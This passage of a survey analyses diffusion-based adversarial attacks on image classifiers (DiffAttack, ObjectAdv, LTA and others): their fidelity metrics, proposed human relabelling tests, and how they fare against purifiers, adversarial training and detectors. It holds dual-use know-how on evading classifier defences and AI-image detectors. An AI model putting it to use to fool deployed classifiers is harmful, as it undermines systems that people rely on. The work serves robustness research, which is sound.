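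NIMA mostly rises as SSIM falls, so the images that least resemble their photographs tend to score highest for appearance. Small differences in NIMA are also unreliable, since the clean photographs score 4.99 here and 5.15 in the Adversarial Content Attack's tests, although both use the ImageNet-compatible dataset.

To test whether separate stages help, Jiang and colleagues built a one-stage version that drops the LoRA fine-tuning and maximizes $R_a-\lambda\|z_0-\bar z_0\|_2$, where $\bar z_0$ is the final latent. Raising $\lambda$ made the images more faithful but weakened the attack. The two-stage version balanced faithfulness and attack strength better. But the one-stage version lacks both the fine-tuning and the separation. Adding the penalty to a fine-tuned model would show whether the separation itself matters. The second stage still has a trade-off, since guiding more denoising steps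 strengthens the attack but worsens the images.

### Confining the changes to the object

*ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the background alone. The attack averages the cross-attention maps for each word of the category name, rescales them and marks every region above 0.5 as part of the object. Outside these regions, it keeps the clean image's latent and attention maps.

ObjectAdv inverts the photograph through five steps of a 50-step schedule. During the remaining denoising, the prompt uses a similar category suggested by ChatGPT instead of the true one, which for a lorikeet might be "cockatoo". The loss rewards mistakes by the surrogate and changes in the cross-attention maps, and penalizes changes in the self-attention maps. Another term smooths the edge of the mask so that the object doesn't look pasted in.

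With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ObjectAdv has an LPIPS of 0.053 and a PSNR of 28.1, compared with 0.137 and 22.7 for DiffAttack. It fools ResNet-50 on 99.2% of images. A version without the mask fools it on 99.5%, and one with a random mask on 84.6%, so the object is evidently a good place to attack. But ObjectAdv transfers less well, with an average success rate of 45.3% on the five other classifiers, compared with 62.0% for DiffAttack.

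These scores average over the whole picture, which favours attacks that change only part of it. Suppose the object fills a quarter of the image and contains all the change. The squared error inside the object is then four times the average, so a PSNR of 28.1 for the whole image means about 22.1 for the object, slightly worse than DiffAttack's average. The object also determines the label, and the prompt pushes it towards another category. An image in which a lorikeet has become a cockatoo would still get excellent scores if the background were unchanged.

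ObjectAdv's FID of 26.8 needs similar caution. Zhao and colleagues compare it with 62.6 for DiffAttack, the same figure as in DiffAttack's original tests, where clean photographs scored 57.8. If both scores were computed against the same reference images, ObjectAdv's pictures would be much closer to ImageNet than unaltered photographs are. The reference images more likely differ, and Zhao and colleagues don't specify theirs.

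#### Counting only the faithful images

Zhao and colleagues argue that badly distorted images shouldn't count as successes, and recalculate the success rates using only images with a PSNR above 22. The table gives the averages, in percent, over the five classifiers other than ResNet-50.

| Attack | All images | PSNR above 22 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 62.0 | 33.2 |
| Adversarial Content Attack | 58.7 | 6.7 |
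| VENOM | 50.6 | 15.9 |
| ObjectAdv | 45.3 | 40.8 |

They conclude that the older attacks transfer mainly by distorting the images. This may not follow, because they don't state whether the success rates after filtering are shares of all images or only of those that passed the filter. DiffAttack's success rate on ResNet-50 falls from 96.3% to 54.2%. If the rates are shares of all images, between 54.2% and 57.9% of its images passed the filter. These faithful images would then fool the other classifiers 57% to 61% of the time, almost as often as the full set, so the drop in transfer would come from discarding images.

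But ObjectAdv's results don't fit this reading. At least 98.5% of its images would have passed, yet its success rate on ViT-B falls from 36.8% to 30.1%, a bigger drop than removing 1.5% of the images could cause. If the rates are shares of only the images that passed, no more than about 8% of DiffAttack's images can have a PSNR above 22, which is hard to reconcile with their average of 22.7. Neither reading fits the whole table, so the table doesn't show how much of the transfer comes from distortion.

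A second filter keeps images with an FID below 45, but Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they apply FID, which compares sets of images, to individual images.

### What people have judged

The original evaluations of DiffAttack and the Adversarial Content Attack rely on automatic scores and example pictures. *SCA* and *ObjectAdv* report no human study. Jiang and colleagues also use scores for APA, but acknowledge that these can't fully measure visual consistency. They examined a few examples themselves and saw subtle changes, mainly in the background.

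Three studies mentioned earlier did ask people, and they asked different questions.

| Study | Raters | Question | Did raters choose a label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTA (2026) | 8 people, 50 images per attack | Is this image original or modified? | No |
| ImageNet attack competition (2021) | 5 annotators for meaning, 5 for quality | Does it still mean the same thing? How good is it? | No |
| GAN attack by Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) | 5 online workers per image | Which class does this show? | Yes |

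Only the LTA study includes DiffAttack, whose images passed for originals 57.0% of the time. In an even mix of those images and untouched photographs, the raters would have been right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for LTA's own images. So people still notice many of DiffAttack's changes. The study had eight raters, so one very suspicious rater could lower DiffAttack's 57.0% by about seven points.

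The raters' answers don't establish what the images show. A rater might accept a picture as original because the fire engine has become a flawless tow truck, or reject it because of a smudge that leaves the fire engine recognizable. The competition's question about meaning comes closer to testing whether content is kept, but its winning images came from ordinary pixel attacks. The 2018 workers chose labels, but for generated images that had no original photograph for comparison.

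Researchers could use *SCOOTER*'s procedure for such images, but to check the labels they would need to ask people to identify the object.

### A blind relabelling test

An adequate test would start with photographs that all the target models label correctly, and prepare each one as an original, an unattacked reconstruction and an attacked image. Each rater would see only one version of any photograph and wouldn't know which version it was. Otherwise, a rater who had seen the original photograph of a fire engine, for example, would recognize it in a version that other people would call a tow truck.

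Raters would choose from a short list containing the true label, the target model's wrong answer and a few similar categories, plus "something else" and "can't tell". ImageNet has many dog breeds and bird species that most people can't name, so the list should include example pictures, or the researchers should recruit people who know the animals. Raters would say whether the picture looked altered only after choosing a label, because asking this first would make them look for flaws instead of the object.

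Suppose people choose the official label for 95% of the originals, 93% of the reconstructions and 80% of the attacked images. Reconstruction then lowers agreement with the label by two points, and the attack lowers it by another 13. With 300 photographs and a majority vote for each image, a 13-point difference would be more than four standard errors, so a fairly small test would be enough to detect the attack's effect.

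Researchers should count an attack as successful only when the target model is wrong and most raters still choose the original label. They can't estimate the success rate by multiplying the share of images that fool the target by the share that still show the object, because an image that has lost its object is especially likely to fool the target. If 60 of 100 images fool the target and 20 no longer show the object, multiplying gives 48 successes, but there are only 40 if all 20 are among the 60.

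## Do the images get past defences?

Images from diffusion attacks often survive purification and adversarial training better than images from pixel attacks, but most published tests use old defences. Purification cleans an image before it reaches the classifier, using a diffusion model to add random noise and then remove it. Adversarial training trains the classifier to resist attacks by using attacked images with their correct labels.

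### Why the images might survive purification

DiffPure, a diffusion purifier from 2022, relies on noise to hide the attacker's changes. If $x$ is the photograph and $\delta$ the attacker's change to it, the purifier produces

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

and then denoises the result. The noise should hide $\delta$ while leaving enough of $x$ for the denoiser to rebuild the picture.

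Adding noise and then denoising removes fine changes better than broad ones. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and the signal level is 0.91, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. Raising one pixel by 0.03 moves its noisy value by about a tenth of that, which is too little for a denoiser to distinguish from noise. But if the attacker raises a whole block of 16 by 16 pixels by 0.03, the noise mostly averages out over the 256 pixels, and the block's average moves by about one and a half standard deviations of its own noise. The denoiser may well keep this change, since a slightly brighter patch of wall also looks natural.

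Diffusion attacks tend to produce broad changes. In the DiffAttack paper, Chen and colleagues argue that the attack's five denoising steps have in effect already put their images through a purifier. The gradient also passes back through those steps, so the optimization tends to produce changes that survive denoising.

A stronger purifier might still undo the attack by adding more noise. At a signal level of 0.5, the block's average would move by only half a standard deviation. But more noise destroys more of the photograph. *ADBM* (2024), a paper on diffusion purifiers, found that adding noising steps steadily increased robustness and lowered accuracy on clean images. A purifier can also use a different diffusion model, which may remove changes that the attacker's model kept.

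### DiffAttack's tests

Chen and colleagues made adversarial images with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and tested them against ten defences:

- HGD removes noise with a network trained to restore the classifier's internal features.
- R&P randomly resizes and pads the image.
- NIPS-r3 took third place in a 2017 defence competition.
- Randomized smoothing combines the classifier's answers on many noisy copies of the image.
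- NRP is a purifier that doesn't use diffusion. It and DiffPure protected Inception-v3 itself.
- The other four defences are adversarially trained networks (Adv-Inc-v3, Inc-v3-ens3, Inc-v3-ens4 and IncRes-v2-ens).

The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. For NRP and DiffPure, the paper reports only the accuracy restored, so the table's figures are that amount plus the accuracy without a defence.

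| Defence | DiffAttack | Natural Color Fool | PI-FGSM | S²I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 62.0 | 71.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 |
| R&P | 65.5 | 66.4 | 68.6 | 76.5 |
| NIPS-r3 | 70.0 | 74.6 | 57.2 | 73.3 |
| Randomized smoothing | 52.8 | 29.0 | 37.1 | 65.0 |
| Four adversarially trained models (average) | 47.8 | 51.4 | 48.5 | 54.7 |
| Inception-v3, no defence | 13.9 | 17.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Inception-v3 with NRP | 16.2 | 28.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
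| Inception-v3 with DiffPure | 27.8 | 32.2 | 21.5 | 47.0 |

DiffPure restores 13.9 points of accuracy against DiffAttack and 47.0 against S²I-FGSM, as one would expect if it mainly removes fine noise. But it restores only 14.8 points against Natural Color Fool, which recolours the photograph without denoising, so broad changes may be enough to get past purification.

A small recovery in accuracy under a defence doesn't necessarily mean the attack is stronger. DiffPure restores more accuracy against PI-FGSM than against DiffAttack, but accuracy against PI-FGSM is still the lowest because it starts from zero. PI-FGSM's images are much more visibly altered, though, with an FID of 92.5 compared with 62.3 for DiffAttack.

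DiffAttack is the strongest attack against five of the eight defences other than NRP and DiffPure. It loses clearly to Natural Color Fool under randomized smoothing and to PI-FGSM under NIPS-r3. Average accuracy across the eight defences is 53.8% under PI-FGSM, 55.2% under DiffAttack and 55.8% under Natural Color Fool, so the three are nearly tied. DiffAttack transfers unusually badly from Inception-v3, the surrogate used here, and another surrogate might have given it a clearer lead.

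### The Adversarial Content Attack's tests

In the Adversarial Content Attack paper, Chen and colleagues used ViT-B as the surrogate and tested 11 defences: HGD, R&P, NIPS-r3, DiffPure, three of the adversarially trained networks, JPEG compression, a reduction in the number of colour levels, and two ResNets designed to rely less on texture.

Against defended models, the attack succeeded on 58.1% of images on average, compared with 31.2% for Natural Color Fool. The defences hardly reduced the attack's success rate, which was 58.7% on undefended models.

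Without DiffPure, the classifier Inc-v3-ens3 mislabelled 59.8% of the attacked images and 6.8% of the clean photographs. With DiffPure, the attack's success rate was 63.7%, but the classifier also mislabelled 15.4% of the clean photographs. Chen and colleagues conclude that purification helps the attack by lowering the classifier's confidence in the true label.

To separate the attack's effect from these ordinary mistakes, we can assume that any photograph mislabelled when clean is also mislabelled when attacked. Without DiffPure, the classifier labels 93.2 of every hundred clean photographs correctly, and the attack fools it on 53.0 of those. With DiffPure, the attack fools it on 48.3 of 84.6. Both rates are about 57%, so DiffPure seems neither to undo the attack nor to help it.

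### HAM and IDATA

Wang and colleagues tested HAM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives success rates in percent, so higher numbers now mean a stronger attack. ACA is the Adversarial Content Attack.

| Defence | HAM | ACA | DiffAttack | Natural Color Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 69.6 | 57.4 | 60.5 | 34.3 |
| R&P | 59.9 | 58.5 | 51.5 | 38.7 |
| NIPS-r3 | 61.4 | 59.2 | 55.9 | 32.1 |
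| DiffPure | 83.9 | 69.4 | 78.0 | 84.1 |
| Adv-Inc-v3 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| Inc-v3-ens3 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 60.8 | 36.2 |
| Inc-v3-ens4 | 66.6 | 65.6 | 62.6 | 38.3 |
| IncRes-v2-ens | 60.5 | 60.7 | 54.4 | 30.8 |
| Average | 67.1 | 62.1 | 60.7 | 41.2 |

The 10.5% improvement that Wang and colleagues report is over DiffAttack. HAM leads the Adversarial Content Attack, which is stronger than DiffAttack, by five points.

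Natural Color Fool does slightly better than HAM under DiffPure, although it is much weaker against every other defence. Wang and colleagues don't name the classifier used with DiffPure, but the numbers would fit ResNet-50, the surrogate. Without a defence, ResNet-50 mislabels 89.8% of Natural Color Fool's images, 95.2% of HAM's and 95.3% of those from the pixel attack DIM. With DiffPure, DIM's success rate is only 26.8%. If the classifier was ResNet-50, DiffPure removes most of DIM's effect but little of the other two attacks' effect, and the DiffPure results don't measure transfer to other models.

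In Pan and colleagues' tests with Mixer-B as the surrogate, IDATA averaged 62.8% on the same four adversarially trained networks, compared with 61.0% for the Adversarial Content Attack, 47.5% for DiffAttack and 21.0% for PI-FGSM.

They also placed four purifiers in front of Mixer-B. The table gives the success rate without a defence and how many points each purifier lowers it. The DiffAttack tests did not use two of these purifiers, OSGD and GuidedDiffusionPur.

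| Attack | No defence (%) | NRP | OSGD | DiffPure | GuidedDiffusionPur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDATA | 96.4 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| DiffAdvMAP | 98.9 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 20.1 |
| DiffAttack | 83.1 | 16.6 | 15.2 | 13.9 | 26.5 |
| ACA | 92.5 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 21.1 |
| DI-FGSM | 100.0 | 40.0 | 48.5 | 52.4 | 59.5 |

Denoising during an attack may help the image survive purification, but the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. IDATA survives purification best, and its latent passes through 20 denoising steps, compared with DiffAttack's five. But the Adversarial Content Attack's noise passes through all 50 steps, and DiffPure removes slightly more of its success than of DiffAttack's. IDATA's restriction to coarse changes may matter as much as the number of steps.

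Two of the DiffPure figures are also doubtful because they may not be new measurements. The losses for DiffAttack and DI-FGSM, 13.9 and 52.4 points, exactly match the gains in the DiffAttack paper, which used Inception-v3 instead of Mixer-B.

### The Latent Transfer Attack

Shaar and colleagues tested LTA against five defences. The table gives success rates in percent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. "Best pixel attack" is the strongest of six pixel attacks against each defence, and GI-FGSM is the weakest in every row.

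| Defence | LTA | DiffAttack | Best pixel attack | GI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 57.6 | 46.5 | 44.8 | 40.9 |
| HGD | 91.3 | 38.5 | 77.4 | 25.2 |
| NRP | 77.3 | 47.0 | 57.7 | 37.7 |
| Randomized smoothing | 64.1 | 40.6 | 32.9 | 29.1 |
| DiffPure | 63.9 | 35.5 | 29.4 | 15.9 |

LTA is the strongest attack in every row, even though it never runs a denoiser. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it reaches 88.1% under DiffPure and 99.4% under HGD. Shaar and colleagues think LTA's images are hard to purify because its broad changes follow the content of the picture and are hard to separate from it. The size of the changes could also explain much of the result, since LTA's LPIPS is nearly twice DiffAttack's.

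DiffAttack is a useful comparison because it changes images less. Against DiffPure, it outperforms every pixel attack crafted on ResNet-50, although several of those attacks transfer much better to undefended models. This is some of the best evidence that changes made with diffusion models resist purification.

In the adversarial-training row, all six pixel attacks succeed on 40.9% to 44.8% of images, which suggests that the defended models make many of these mistakes without an attack. Shaar and colleagues don't give the models' error rate on clean photographs, so it's unclear how many of the mistakes the attack causes.

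### Old defences and fixed attacks

HGD, R&P, NIPS-r3 and the adversarially trained Inception networks all date from 2017 or 2018. Their developers designed them mainly to resist bounded pixel noise, which unrestricted attacks don't use. The results show that these defences don't protect against broader changes, but they don't show that a defence designed for such changes would fail too.

The tests also understate what a determined attacker could do, because most of these attacks don't take the defence into account. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two attacks on CIFAR-10 that change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. With the purifier DiffPure, accuracy is 71.0% against AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, but falls to 46.8% when the attacker uses the purifier's gradients and averages them over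 its random noise.

### Newer purifiers

*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) tested a faster purifier on Diff-PGD, a demanding test because that attack tends to produce changes that survive denoising. ViT-B/16 kept 34.1% accuracy with the new purifier, compared with 16.6% with DiffPure. Swin-B kept 53.9% and ConvNeXt kept 49.1%, which are 8.8 and 6.2 points higher than with DiffPure. The new purifier takes about 0.1 seconds per ImageNet image. A better denoiser can evidently remove some adversarial changes that survive a weaker one, although ViT-B/16 still mislabelled about two-thirds of the images.

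Dai and colleagues designed their purifier for unrestricted attacks as well as pixel attacks. It blurs the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, then a diffusion model trained to sharpen clean pictures adds new detail. They concede that blurring alone may do little against unrestricted attacks, which don't add a separate layer of noise to the image.

They tested the purifier on CIFAR-10 with pixel attacks and with AdvDiff, which generates its images from random noise. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent. The fine-tuned version had extra training on CIFAR-10.

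| Purifier | AutoAttack | AdvDiff |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 71.0 | 21.6 |
| Dai and colleagues' purifier | 82.0 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuned version | 85.6 | 37.7 |

The new purifier helps against AdvDiff, but it still fails on more than 60% of the images. Some of these may not be real failures, since AdvDiff's images don't always show the intended class. Human labels would show how many images a perfect purifier could restore.

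### Current robust classifiers

*SCOOTER* tests a stronger classifier, the ResNet-50 that was most robust on RobustBench against changes of up to 4 levels out of 255. It attacks this classifier directly with three diffusion attacks (DiffAttack, the Adversarial Content Attack and AdvPP) and three colour attacks. All the attacks start from 2,966 photographs that the classifier labelled correctly.

All six attacks produced images that fooled the classifier. Then 346 people rated real and attacked images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). None of the attacks met the standard for passing, which was an average rating statistically equivalent to that of real photographs, to within 0.2 points.

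One explanation is that a robust classifier forces an attacker to make larger, more visible changes. Repeating the study with an ordinary ResNet-50 would test this. The attacks also used the robust model's gradients, as AdvDiffuser did in its tests on RobustBench models. Neither experiment measures how well images made on an ordinary surrogate transfer to a current robust classifier.

### Training on diffusion-made adversarial images

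In the DiffAttack paper, Chen and colleagues suggest adding their images to a classifier's training set. They hope this would improve robustness while lowering clean accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training does, or even raising it. They leave the experiment to future work. The HAM, IDATA and LTA papers test existing defences instead of training new ones.

Developers already use diffusion models to generate extra pictures for adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trained classifiers to align their features with a diffusion model's internal features, and found that this consistently improved adversarial training across several datasets. But neither method trains the classifier on images made by changing an inverted latent.

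Adversarial training on these images would be slow. At DiffAttack's speed of about 30 seconds per image, making one adversarial copy of each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would take about 415 days on a single RTX 3090. Ordinary adversarial training makes new attacks as the classifier changes, which would multiply this time. Images that no longer show the original object would also train the classifier on incorrect labels.

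A fair experiment would compare a classifier trained on attacked images with one trained on unattacked reconstructions, since the reconstructions alone might help. It would test both on attacks that neither was trained on.

### Detecting the images

A defender could also reject suspicious images before classifying them. SCOOTER tested GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, as a preliminary check for visible alterations. It consistently flagged images from four of the six attacks, which must include at least one diffusion attack.

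Detectors of AI-generated images are another possible defence, because Stable Diffusion's decoder produces the final image in most of these attacks. Some detectors reconstruct an image with a diffusion model or its autoencoder and use the reconstruction error to judge whether the image is generated.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested three such detectors, DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE, on four generators, using 5,000 real ImageNet photographs and 5,000 generated pictures in each test set. The detectors worked reliably on unattacked images, but a 100-step attack that changed pixel values by at most 8 levels out of 255 cut their accuracy to nearly zero for every generator. The attack targeted the detectors themselves, so the results don't show whether they would catch images from DiffAttack or similar methods. But an attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool it and the classifier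 together.

A detector might also flag every picture that has passed through Stable Diffusion, including harmless edits. Researchers could test this by giving it original photographs, unattacked reconstructions and attacked images. If it flagged the last two equally often, it would be detecting the image generator rather than the attack.
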